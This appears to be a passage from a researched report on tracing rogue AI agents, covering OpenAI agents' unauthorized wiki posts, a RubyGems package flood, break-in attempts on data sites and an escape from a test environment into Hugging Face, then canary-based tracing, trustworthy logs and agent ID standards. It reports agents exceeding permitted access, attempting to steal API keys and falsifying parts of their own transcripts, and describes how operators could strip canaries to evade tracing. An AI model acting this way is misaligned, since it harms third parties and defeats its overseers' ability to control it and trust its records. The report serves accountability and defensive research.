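OpenAI at first told Reuters it could not respond meaningfully to a report it hadn't seen, since both Reuters and the researchers had declined to share it. But its spokesperson said the activity in Germany had nothing to do with the intrusion into Hugging Face, which suggests the company already knew something about the German activity. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks.

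*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had published the story. OpenAI called the episode a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions, but did not say what it had known or when. It argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. On 7 September the European Commission said that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because EU law can require AI companies to report serious incidents within 15 days.

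Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's silence a cover-up, citing the visits in June and a letter of 31 August in which OpenAI answered questions from members of Congress without mentioning the wiki. The logs are good evidence that somebody at OpenAI had seen the posts long before the letter. They don't show how high up in the company people knew about them, or who decided to say nothing.

Still, OpenAI's confirmation is good evidence of ownership. A company gains little by falsely admitting to an embarrassing incident, and OpenAI can check its own records, so its admission is more useful than the one from Rathbun's anonymous operator. OpenAI's account is weaker evidence of what happened, because the company chose what to include.

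### Connecting traces on different sites

Within hours of the wiki report, other people were finding more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, had his own AI agent search the web for odd names and phrases from the published posts. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that he and other volunteers in an online group called Swarmchasers traced probable agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most finds were only a handful of posts.

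Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher in Massachusetts had set up in 2008. The article also reports more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites, in which agents worked together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa.

Reuters reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups. Satter and Seetharaman explain in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that many of them looked for strings of data from the German wiki that also appeared elsewhere at around the same time, identical or similar usernames, and work on the same obscure questions. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 new sites and Von Arx's group counted 23, but everyone Reuters spoke to agreed there were more than ten. Reuters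 could not verify every claim.

These kinds of match vary in strength. A long random string on two sites is very good evidence of a connection, since nobody would produce it twice by chance. A shared username is weaker evidence because unconnected agents may choose the same obvious name. A shared question, even an obscure one, may be weaker still because two AI companies could be using the same set of test questions. The match would then show that two groups of agents had the same task, but not that they had the same owner.

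The date of a post also matters, because the researchers put all their wiki data online on 4 September, and from then on a hoaxer could copy strings and names from it. Posts from May or June don't have this problem, provided that the website, not the poster, supplied the date.

The agreement between the six investigators is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them compared their finds with the same wiki posts. A mistake about those posts could have misled several of them at once.

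Different groups of agents can also have the same owner. Von Arx and colleagues think the wiki agents were a separate group from the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Nolan explains that the wiki agents had permission to read the web, whereas the Hugging Face attackers had first escaped from a closed test environment. An investigator who noticed that the two groups behaved differently could easily have wrongly concluded that they came from different companies.

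### Linking RubyGems to OpenAI

Wiedermann-Möller was also the first to notice that agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems. Kitts and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the wiki report, published the full case on 11 September, four months after the flood. They relied on the detector result, the agents' names and similarities to the wiki.

Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, 15 gave "oai" as their author, and one listed a Gmail address beginning with "openai". Someone else could easily have planted these clues to frame OpenAI. But a false flag works only if people notice it, and nobody took up these clues in public for four months.

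The similarities to the wiki are more persuasive, though they are stronger for some packages than for others. The agents that uploaded another 83 packages to RubyGems on 18 June were retrieving 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The flood in May involved different files of a similar kind, mostly from British local government. The other evidence linking the May packages to the wiki is that the agents used similar methods. Across the whole set, 1,397 packages mention a service from the company Jina that converts web pages into text, which the wiki agents also used heavily. Many mention example.com, a placeholder address that the wiki agents used to test whether they could post. Neither is very distinctive, because anyone can use Jina's service and programmers often use example.com.

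The best match connects the wiki to the small batch in June, while the big flood in May is connected only by resemblance. The timing gives some support to the May connection. The flood came almost two weeks before the agents' first successful post on DseWiki, on 24 May, so whoever was behind it could not have been imitating posts they had read there. By June a copycat could have imitated those posts, but only after finding a wiki that hardly anyone visited.

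In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, a blog post about the report of the same name, Willison (2026) finds the overlap with the wiki the most convincing clue. This seems right, especially since OpenAI had by then confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. Willison also notes that one agent had left a comment in its code describing it as a malicious crawler for documents from Southwark. The comment had been in a public package all along, and it explains much of what had puzzled the security companies in May.

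OpenAI then confirmed that the agents in this case were also its own. *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the company's statement that "our agents used the RubyGems platform to access the internet" for benign tasks and to retrieve public information. That description is generous, since Kitts and colleagues also found that the agents had tried to steal users' API keys, the codes that let software act on a person's account. The researchers don't know whether the attempt succeeded. RubyGems fixed the flaw in July, after someone discovered it independently.

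The researchers understood from conversations with people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the community its agents were responsible. Willison sees two explanations, both of which fit the public evidence, and he thinks both are bad. Either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs after two similar incidents, or it had found the attack and decided not to contact RubyGems.

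### The urlquery.net records and the Australian government

urlquery.net is a security service that visits a web address on a user's behalf and reports what it finds there. Many of its reports are public. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, a study from the AI research organisation Transluce, searched them for traces of agents and released tens of thousands of suspicious queries. Here there were no chatty posts or revealing usernames to work with, and the study is careful to separate what it can show from what it suspects.

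Cable and colleagues' firmest findings concern attempts to break into the websites of organisations that publish data. Agents targeted the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, the statistics site Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency, on 20 and 21 June. In each case they were looking for ordinary information and turned to hacking when other methods failed. The researchers directly link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian agency to the DseWiki agents because the targets, tactics and timing match, but they don't make the same direct link for New Mexico.

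They also find evidence that agents were using the service from 6 March, two months before the RubyGems flood. The first case was a search for Thai drug-enforcement statistics that became more elaborate each time an approach failed. From mid-April, the same technique appeared in thousands of requests, many to sources that the wiki agents also used. This traffic collapsed on the same day as the activity on DseWiki, which would be unlikely if the two operations were unrelated. But only the shared technique connects this traffic to the March search, which somebody else could have carried out.

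The study describes its evidence from November 2025 as weaker. It consists of bursts of attempts to find old theme park statistics and Thai government data, which were less sophisticated and could have been made by a person with a simple script. The study suggests that agents may have picked up their habits over one or more training runs, going from looking things up in November to attempting break-ins by May, but it says the evidence doesn't prove this. The idea depends partly on the November queries having come from the same line of agents, which is the study's least certain claim.

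The study found no sign that any of the three break-in attempts worked. But the public reports can't rule it out, because urlquery.net also offers private scans and the agents may have used other services.

On the day the study came out, 23 September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues think the announcement probably overlaps with their findings, but they found only a small number of unsuccessful attempts against one agency, while Albanese described successful intrusions into several websites. A government can examine its own servers, so it may well have evidence that never appeared in a public scan.

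The urlquery.net and RubyGems attributions both rely on the wiki case. If OpenAI had denied owning the wiki agents and people had believed it, the other two attributions would also have been weaker. An investigator who combines evidence from all three cases to estimate how likely it is that OpenAI was responsible therefore has to avoid counting the wiki evidence more than once.

### Why it took so long

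These agents did little to hide whose they were, putting the company's name or initials in usernames, package names and an email address. Even so, outsiders took more than three months from the first successful post to identify the DseWiki agents, four months to explain the RubyGems flood, and more than six months to notice the activity that began on urlquery.net in March. OpenAI-related addresses had visited the wiki 11 weeks before the researchers published, but the public learned about the agents from the researchers.

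Each victim had only a small piece of the evidence. DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up what must have looked like vandalism, RubyGems received a strange flood of packages, and urlquery.net had some strange scans. None of them had a particular reason to share what they had seen with the others. OpenAI, the one organisation that could have connected all three, didn't do so publicly. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters on 9 September that OpenAI had not been in touch.

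Volunteers found further sites within hours of the wiki report's publication. The RubyGems case followed in a week, and Transluce published 12 days after that. The evidence in those cases had been public for months, but investigators had lacked a well-documented example to compare it with and had not considered that an AI company might be behind what looked like spam or crime.

Delay can also destroy evidence. DseWiki keeps past versions of a page only for edits of more than 64 characters, and another affected site only for edits of more than 100, so some deleted pages cannot be recovered. A site owner who finds a flood of strange posts should save a copy, along with the dates and network addresses, before deleting them.

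Outsiders also can't see how the agents reasoned or what instructions they had. Kitts and colleagues say they don't know why the agents chose RubyGems. The public traces were much better evidence of whose agents these were than of what the agents, or the people responsible for them, intended.

Tracing the agents would have been much harder if they had used neutral names, if DseWiki had kept its visitor log private, or if their owner had been under less scrutiny from journalists and regulators than OpenAI. The Swarmchasers have already had this difficulty. When Axios wrote about them in September, they could read what agents had posted on the sites they had recently found, but had not yet traced most of those sites to any company.

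## Tracing an agent through the model provider's records

When an agent leaves no useful traces in public, its model provider's records may still lead to the account behind it. Finding the right record is hard because the provider knows the accounts but not what the agents did, and the victim, who does know what the agent did, can't tell whose account it used.

### How the origin of the Hugging Face attack emerged

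On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that a system of autonomous agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains how the agents got in and mentions more than 17,000 recorded events. But the company didn't know which model the agents used, or even whether it was an open-weight model or a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed.

Hugging Face had unusually detailed evidence but still couldn't tell from it who was responsible. The agents had taken over a server at another company and used it as a base, and Hugging Face had retrieved some of their logs from it. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

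OpenAI had its own evidence. According to its technical report, a monitoring tool alerted staff on 27 June that something was scanning the company's research network. They traced the activity to agents taking a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff found that someone had gained administrator access to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and took it offline. Agents found a way through the rebuilt version three days later and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

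OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate what its agents were doing inside its network. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in a stranger's account at another company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because its attacker had taken them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

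The credentials connected the two investigations because they were secret, distinctive and present in both sets of records. But the discovery was partly luck, since OpenAI had called about exposed passwords, not to ask whether its agents were the attackers. The discovery came a week after the attack ended, even though both companies had security teams and one was the other's customer. A small business might not have known whom to call. Unlike in most cases, nobody had to find out who was behind an account, because OpenAI was both the provider and the operator.

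### Planting a signal for the provider to find

Chocron and colleagues propose deliberately putting distinctive content, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The agent passes the canary to its model, so it ends up in the provider's records next to an account, as the stolen credentials did by accident.

Tracing an agent involves five parties: the victim, the agent, its operator, the model provider and an authority. The authority could be a police force, a platform's abuse team or another body that the provider has agreed to deal with. Neither the operator nor the agent has to cooperate.

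Suppose an agent is running a romance scam by text message, and a victim reports it. The authority continues the conversation in the victim's place and sends a message containing an invented reference number. It notes the time and asks each participating provider to search its records for a short period around then, long enough to allow for delays and differences between clocks. The provider searches the model inputs from every session active in that period and ranks the sessions that match. It can then warn the account holder, suspend the account or, if the law allows, tell the authority whose account it is.

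When an agent can't be contacted, the authority has to predict where it will go next and leave the canary there, for example in a file that triggers an alert when opened. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the canary and the search finds nothing.

A reference number is a lexical canary, an exact string that the provider looks for. This works well if the operator isn't trying to hide. But an operator who is hiding can use software to remove or reword unusual strings before they reach the model, and a scam agent doesn't need the reference number anyway.

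A semantic canary is recognisable by its meaning, style or structure, whatever the exact words. For example, the authority might write as an angry customer, or make a web page look like a library catalogue. The customer's anger is still recognisable after the operator's software rewords the message. The software could remove the anger too, but an agent trying to manipulate someone needs to know their mood, so removing the canary should make the agent worse at its task. This works only if the authority picks properties that matter to the task, because the operator can remove any others without harming the agent's performance.

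Many customers are angry at any moment, so one such property is not enough to identify anyone. The authority instead draws a secret combination of *k* properties from a longer list of *n*, and the provider reports any session in which it finds at least *m* of them. The operator may know the list and all three numbers, but not which properties the authority drew.

### How well canaries worked in tests

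Chocron and colleagues tested this in three settings. For conversations, they generated 200,000 synthetic twelve-turn chats and used 30 writing habits as possible canaries. For web browsing, they planted canaries in 10,000 real web pages and compared these with about 200,000 unmarked ones. For hacking, they built an agent on a small model, Qwen 3.5-9B, and had it attempt 15 practice challenges. None of the tests used a commercial provider's logs or a real criminal's agent.

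Lexical canaries worked almost perfectly when nothing interfered. The search found every reference code in the conversations and every random identifier in the hacking challenges. But ordinary processing of web pages can remove a canary before it reaches the model, so it matters where the authority puts it. In the hacking tests, identifiers in filenames survived two kinds of filter 90% and 77% of the time, while those in a page's hidden metadata survived 24% and 62% of the time. Filtering also cut the share of challenges the agent solved from 46% to 27% with one filter and 9% with the other. The researchers still don't recommend lexical canaries against a determined operator, because a more careful filter could change the strings without changing the meaning.

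For semantic canaries, they planted five properties at a time and tested two kinds of evasion. In general rewording, software rephrased everything without access to the list of properties. In targeted rewriting, it had the list and changed every listed property it detected. The percentages below are the shares of marked sessions that the search found, except in the last column, which gives the share of unmarked sessions matched by mistake.

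| Setting | Matches required | No evasion | General rewording | Targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones they were compared with, so the detector had more text to analyze. Some of its success there may be due to length.

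Targeted rewriting barely affected searches of web pages, which repeat their purpose in headings, menus and text, but it made most searches of conversations fail. This is a serious weakness because scams and harassment happen in conversations. Planting more properties helps. With nine, 92% of conversations were still traceable after targeted rewriting if the search required two matches, but only 47% if it required four.

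The evidence on whether evasion makes the agent worse at its task is mixed. In conversations, targeted rewriting doubled the length of messages and lost 28% of names and 27% of numbers. That would probably hurt a scam, but the researchers didn't measure whether a scam would fail. In the hacking tests, targeted rewriting cut the solve rate from 39% to 17% with six planted properties and from 31% to 9% with seven. With five, the solve rate was slightly higher with rewriting (25%) than without it (21%), but each figure comes from only 28 sessions, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

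An operator could also refuse any input that contains at least *m* properties from the list. This prevents every match, but ordinary inputs contain those properties too. At the settings the researchers highlight, the operator would have to throw away 84% of unmarked conversations, 46% of unmarked web pages and 43% of unmarked hacking sessions. That would be a serious problem for a scammer, who couldn't answer most victims, but someone collecting web pages in bulk might accept losing about half of them.

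Chocron and colleagues timed only searches for exact strings, in collections of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions. The time grew in proportion to the number of sessions, and searching the text in the form the model stores it was about twice as fast as searching it letter by letter. A large provider could divide such a search among many machines. To find semantic canaries, it would have to run a classifier on every session in the period, and how much computing power that would take at a provider's scale is still unknown.

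### How many innocent sessions would match

The expected number of false matches is the number of conversations in the time window multiplied by the false-match rate. Suppose a provider has 100,000 active conversations during a ten-minute window. In the tests, the false-match rate was 1.5% when five properties were planted and three were required for a match, so about 1,500 innocent conversations would match. If the authority can narrow the time to a one-minute window containing 10,000 conversations, the number falls to about 150.

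The authority can also plant nine properties and require six. The false-match rate was then 0.20%, or about 20 false matches in 10,000 conversations, but the chance of finding the right conversation falls from 96.4% to 79%. If the agent is still talking, the authority can repeat the test a few minutes later with nine new properties and keep only the sessions that match both times. If the two results were independent, the expected number of false matches would fall to 0.04 (10,000 × 0.002 × 0.002), and the chance of finding the right session both times would be about 62%. They wouldn't be fully independent, because a long, emotional conversation might match twice for the same reason.

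The secret draw also limits what an operator gains by hiding properties in advance. If the list has 30 properties, of which five are planted and three are required, the operator escapes only by hiding at least three of the five. Hiding ten of the 30 perfectly would succeed about 19% of the time, and hiding 15 would succeed half the time. To be certain, the operator would have to hide 28 (*n* − *m* + 1), and the agent would then lack much of what it needs to understand the conversation.

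A correct match can also lead to the wrong person, because it shows only that a session read the planted content. If that content is on a public web page, other people's agents may read it too. The match could also be the authority's own session, if it used a hosted model to write the content. If an agent runs on a stolen key, the match leads to the person whose key was stolen. The provider therefore has to check that what the session did next fits the harm before anyone acts against the account holder.

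### Why a search may find nothing

A victim could ask for a search after an attack is over if it had kept an exact copy of what its server sent to the agent. The agent must have read the canary, but the canary doesn't have to be invented for the purpose. Chocron and colleagues also count any passage the agent has read that is long enough to be unique in the search window. Hugging Face could in principle have asked for such a search on 16 July, using the credentials its servers had leaked. It would have had to ask every large provider, and OpenAI would have had to search its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions.

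The method can't trace agents whose operators run an open-weight model on their own computers, because no provider has a record of the inputs. Chocron and colleagues therefore exclude these agents but include those using rented open-weight models, whose hosts can search their records.

They argue that this covers most dangerous agents because serious attackers want the strongest models. Their examples are an espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 targets, and a single person who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. These cases show that some capable attackers rely on hosted models. But they are weak evidence of how many do, because providers can detect misuse of their own services, while nobody is as well placed to detect an attacker who hosts the model privately.

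Hugging Face's investigation shows that self-hosted models can already do difficult security work. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. So self-hosting isn't a sign of guilt, and as open-weight models improve, it will probably make more agents impossible to trace through a provider's records.

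A search that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret. The agent may have been self-hosted, the operator's software may have removed the canary, or the agent's model provider may have already deleted the records or not taken part.

### Keeping everyone's records searchable

The search happens inside the provider, so the authority doesn't see unrelated sessions, and ordinary operators don't have to register or identify themselves in advance. But the provider has to keep what all its customers send to its models, linked to their accounts, in case someone requests a search. Employees may then have to read sessions that matched by mistake. Semantic searches are more intrusive because they sort sessions by topic. The list of properties for web pages includes religion, health and gambling.

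A government could also misuse the method by planting a canary on a dissident website and asking providers which users' AI assistants had read it. Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit their number and record them for audit. Somebody still has to decide which police forces and companies qualify, and a provider that operates in many countries will face governments that disagree about what is legitimate.

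Providers also have to decide how long to keep records. Long retention helps with slow investigations, but it exposes more people if someone steals or misuses the data. OpenAI and Hugging Face made their connection within a week of the attack, while the public explanation of the RubyGems flood took four months. A provider that deleted its records after 30 days could have answered a request in the first case but not the second.

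A provider can delete the content of a record and keep proof that the event happened. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps the outcome of each decision. This protects privacy, but nobody can search the erased text for a canary. A provider could instead search as soon as a credible request arrives and preserve only the matching sessions while the authority obtains a legal order.

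That could matter a lot when the parties are in different countries. If a victim reports a scam to the police in Kenya and the provider is in the United States, the Kenyan police generally can't force the provider to hand over the account holder's name. They need help from the American authorities, and if the account holder lives in a third country, they may need help there too. Each request takes time, and the provider may delete the records before the last request arrives. The provider can usually suspend the account much sooner under its own terms of service.

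### When the provider investigates itself

Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider searches honestly and is not working with the operator. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both the provider and the operator. To its credit, it identified itself publicly a day after making the connection, though it had kept quiet about its agents on DseWiki. The prospect of lawsuits, such as the one California later brought against OpenAI, also gives a company in this position a reason to reveal less.

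METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days that two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent working at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, selected the data and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and their scope excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

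There was too much material for three people to read, so they had most of it analysed by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out.

The researchers had one good way to check whether OpenAI had given them everything. The agents had coordinated through an improvised message board, so METR picked 100 of their messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. OpenAI had originally provided about 285 transcripts, and the total grew to about 1,300 after METR pointed out gaps. From the sample, METR estimates that these transcripts cover slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the attack. This is good evidence against a large accidental omission, but weaker evidence against a deliberate one, because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.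 Comparing the transcripts with the actions Hugging Face reconstructed from its own records would be a more independent test.

### Logs that people can trust

METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Logs that might be used as evidence therefore need protection from the agents they describe, as well as from the people who run those agents.

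The usual protection against tampering is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone later changes or deletes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. But a person who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that this is detectable only if somebody else holds an earlier fingerprint. A provider could send the latest fingerprint to a regulator or a public timestamping service every few minutes.

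Deleting old log entries for privacy makes it harder to verify the rest of the log. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends that a company either keep the fingerprints needed to verify the remaining entries or accept that nobody can verify entries older than a certain date.

A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded or an entry that was false from the start. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agent logs, guarantees that outsiders can detect altered or reordered entries, but explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the log. *Hearsay* (2026) proposes a second record of every request to the model and every reply, written by a process that the agent's software can't control. Anything that appears only in the second record was omitted from the agent's log, and anything that appears only in the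 agent's log was invented or changed later. Even if the two records match, they can show only that the agent wrote something, not that it was true.

When a customer runs an agent on a hosted model, the provider's records can serve as this second account, because neither the agent nor its operator writes them. They don't show what the agent did elsewhere, so an investigator also needs records from a service that the agent's actions had to pass through. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, imagines a firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. An auditor compares the agent's log with the records of the server that issues permissions and the gateway that delivers the mail. The agent's log shows that someone clicked to confirm one email, but the permission server has no approval for it, so the claim is false. Without the gateway's records,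 the auditor couldn't have told whether the agent's log included every email.

The law is only beginning to require such records. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Zhao points out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a company could comply with a log that its own agent writes. If the company is also the model provider, it may control every other record too. An investigator would then need a copy of the records, or at least their fingerprints, held by someone outside the company since before the incident.

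## Giving AI agents identifiers before they act

An agent ID, attached to a running agent, would lead to information about the agent and, if needed, to its principal. This link would exist before anything went wrong, whereas a search of a provider's records can begin only afterward. The agent would present its ID before dealing with a website, a bank or another agent, and the other side could keep a copy in case of trouble.

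The letters "oai" in the RubyGems package names worked a little like an ID, but anyone could have typed them. If OpenAI's agents had carried an ID that RubyGems could check, the RubyGems security team could have known whom to call on the first day of the flood. The main difficulties are making IDs that outsiders can verify and deciding who may look up the person behind one.

### What an agent ID contains

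*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a basic design in which an ID consists of an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which are any facts worth knowing about the agent. The paper compares an ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up its maintenance and incident history.

The ID attaches to an instance rather than a model. An instance is roughly one user's session with an AI system, including everything that has happened in it so far. If two people use the same model, one may be booking a holiday while the other sends spam, and blocking the model would cut off both. Attaching the ID to the hardware wouldn't work either, because one machine can process requests from many instances at once. In the simplest identifier that Chan and colleagues consider, every instance of a system shares one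 half, and the other half is unique to the instance.

Chan and colleagues suggest starting with three attributes: a system card, which is the developer's description of the system and its tests; a database of past incidents; and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it has created. The links between agents would help if, for example, an agent running phone scams started many sub-agents, perhaps with different providers, and each one made calls through a telephone company. If the company stored each sub-agent's ID with its call records, the police could follow the links from a single call to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably do this by tracing network addresses, so in this case the ID would mainly save time.

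Existing identifiers only partly meet this need. An account or access token usually works at a single service, so it can't show that an agent banned from one forum is the same agent now joining another. Network addresses change, and several users may share one. A CAPTCHA distinguishes people from machines to keep machines out, but it doesn't identify individual machines.

An agent's ID alone may not lead to a person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "identity binding" for checking who the principal is and linking that identity to the agent or its actions. The principal's name doesn't have to be public, since an intermediary can hold it and release it only to authorised parties. More than one party may need to be on record, such as the employee who uses an agent, the manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them both.

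The 2025 paper treats certification separately. A certificate is a checkable statement about the agent, for example that it can use only certain tools, that a person regularly reviews its actions, or that it deletes sensitive information after use. Whoever issues a certificate must be able to revoke it, because it can become misleading. For example, an agent that passes an inspection may later read a web page that contains hidden instructions to steal passwords.

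### One transaction, from registration to disclosure

In August 2026, 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies met for a workshop on infrastructure for AI agents. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the ID system the participants designed, which would make the people and organizations behind agents answerable without naming them in every transaction. Suppose a small biotechnology firm wants its agent to rent AI chips from a cloud company.

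The firm first registers the agent with a third-party registry, linking the agent to the firm as its principal. It also files an agent profile containing a "bill of materials" that lists the underlying model, the evaluations it has undergone and the agent's provider. The profile also names the principal and states what the agent may do and who approved it. The firm can add other details, such as the agent's goals.

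The agent then gets a separate pseudonym for each counterparty, called a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. It shows one to the cloud company and another to the bank that handles the payment, so the two can't match their records by comparing pseudonyms.

The cloud company decides how much to check. For an hour's rental, it might only confirm that the pseudonym exists in the registry, or skip the identity check entirely. For thousands of chips, it might ask for the part of the profile showing who authorised the expense. It can make these checks without learning the firm's name, but it could also require the name and refuse the order if the agent won't let the registry reveal it.

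Suppose the agent uses the chips to break into a hospital's network. The hospital traces the attack to an address at the cloud company, which looks up the pseudonym of the agent that was renting the machine. The hospital then obtains a court order requiring the registry, or a neutral escrow service that holds the sensitive data, to disclose the principal. The hospital never received an ID from the agent, so it depends on the cloud company having stored the pseudonym with its rental records.

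Registering an agent doesn't guarantee that a victim will learn who operates it. If GitHub had required the agent behind the MJ Rathbun account to register, a registry would have had a record of the operator from the start. But Hadfield and colleagues want disclosure to require harm and due process of law. Shambaugh did not think the article was libellous, so a court might have had no grounds to order disclosure. Registration could still have helped him, because GitHub could have blocked the agent's pseudonym without anyone learning who the operator was.

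Separate pseudonyms also make some problems harder to notice. In one scenario Chan and colleagues describe, an agent malfunctions and spams several discussion forums. Each forum reports the same ID to the company running the agent, which sees the pattern and shuts it down. If the agent has a different pseudonym on each forum, the forums can't tell that they are complaining about the same agent. Only the registry can tell, so it would have to collect complaints as well as answer queries.

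The registry also has to decide whether a pseudonym stands for an agent or for its principal. On Moltbook, people had an average of 88 agents each. If every agent had its own pseudonym, someone with 88 agents could look like 88 different people, which could distort an online vote even though it would be harmless in a shop. Chan and colleagues cite a fraudster who took millions of dollars from Spotify by generating music and streaming it through multiple fake accounts. A service that limits each person to one account needs a pseudonym that stays the same across all of a principal's agents.

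Hadfield and colleagues argue that none of this requires new legislation or a new government body, because industry could start with existing and proposed standards. That seems right for issuing pseudonyms, but disclosure will be harder to leave to industry. A registry with customers in many countries will receive demands from many courts and governments, as model providers already do.

### Proving who authorised what

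A program can put any name in a message, but a digital signature is much harder to fake. The signer keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to calculate a signature for a message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. If somebody changes an order from 10 chips to 100 after the agent has signed it, the check fails. The signature doesn't show whose key it is, so the receiver also needs a certificate in which a trusted party links the public key to a name.

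Chan and colleagues consider three ways to attack an ID. An attacker could alter it on its way to the receiver, forge a new one in the issuer's name, or take a genuine ID and use it for a different agent. The encryption that websites already use protects against the first attack, and the issuer's signature against the second. The third is harder to stop because the ID is genuine. To prevent it, the agent has to prove with each message that it holds a private key belonging to the ID, and the operator has to stop anyone else from copying that key.

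Even then, the signature shows only who sent the order, not whether they were allowed to. A delegation credential records that permission. The biotechnology firm's finance director could sign a statement that lets the holder of a certain key rent chips for up to $20,000 until the end of the month. The agent signs its order with that key. The cloud company checks both signatures, the amount and the date, and confirms that the firm hasn't revoked the credential. If the agent orders $50,000 worth of chips, the company can see that the credential doesn't cover it. In a later court case, the firm would struggle to deny that it had approved the first $20,000, and the cloud company would struggle to argue that it thought the agent could spend more.

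Agents often pass work to other agents, which makes it harder to check who authorised what. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, publishes early proposals called Internet-Drafts that may never become standards. One draft, *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), recommends that each step in a chain of delegation only be able to narrow the authority it passes on. For example, a firm's agent might let a sub-agent compare prices but not buy anything. Many systems use bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them and usually carry a fixed set of permissions. Often only the issuer's own policy stops a sub-agent from getting more authority than the agent above it. A cloud company that receives such a token can't verify that the limit held at every step, and it may have no existing agreement with the firm that issued the token.

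Another IETF draft warns against putting all these claims into a single token or label, because the receiver may then think it has verified more than it has. It recommends setting out, for each claim, where the claim appears and who verifies it. For the chip rental, that might look like this:

| Claim | What supports it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| This agent sent the order | A signature made with the agent's key | Whether someone stole the key |
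| The firm approved the order | A signed delegation credential | Whether someone deceived the person who signed it |
| The principal is this firm | The registry's identity check | Who really controls the firm |
| A person reviews the agent's actions | A certificate | Whether the certifier checked, and whether it is still true |

### Where the standards stand

By late 2026, there were many proposals but few finished standards. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026), a guide by a digital identity consultant, opens with two independent proposals for authorising agents, both named AAuth. Dick Hardt's version now contributes to work at the OpenID Foundation. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth, the protocol that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. A third proposal, the AI Identity Management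 System, belongs to WIMSE, an IETF working group on the identity of running programs.

WIMSE's draft on workload credentials, one of the more mature pieces of this work, binds a key to the identity of a running program. According to IETF notes from a meeting in July 2026, the draft had reached the group's last call for comments, the remaining feedback concerned details, and the editors hoped to finish before the next meeting in San Francisco. Such a credential can show which program is making a request, but not who told the program to make it.

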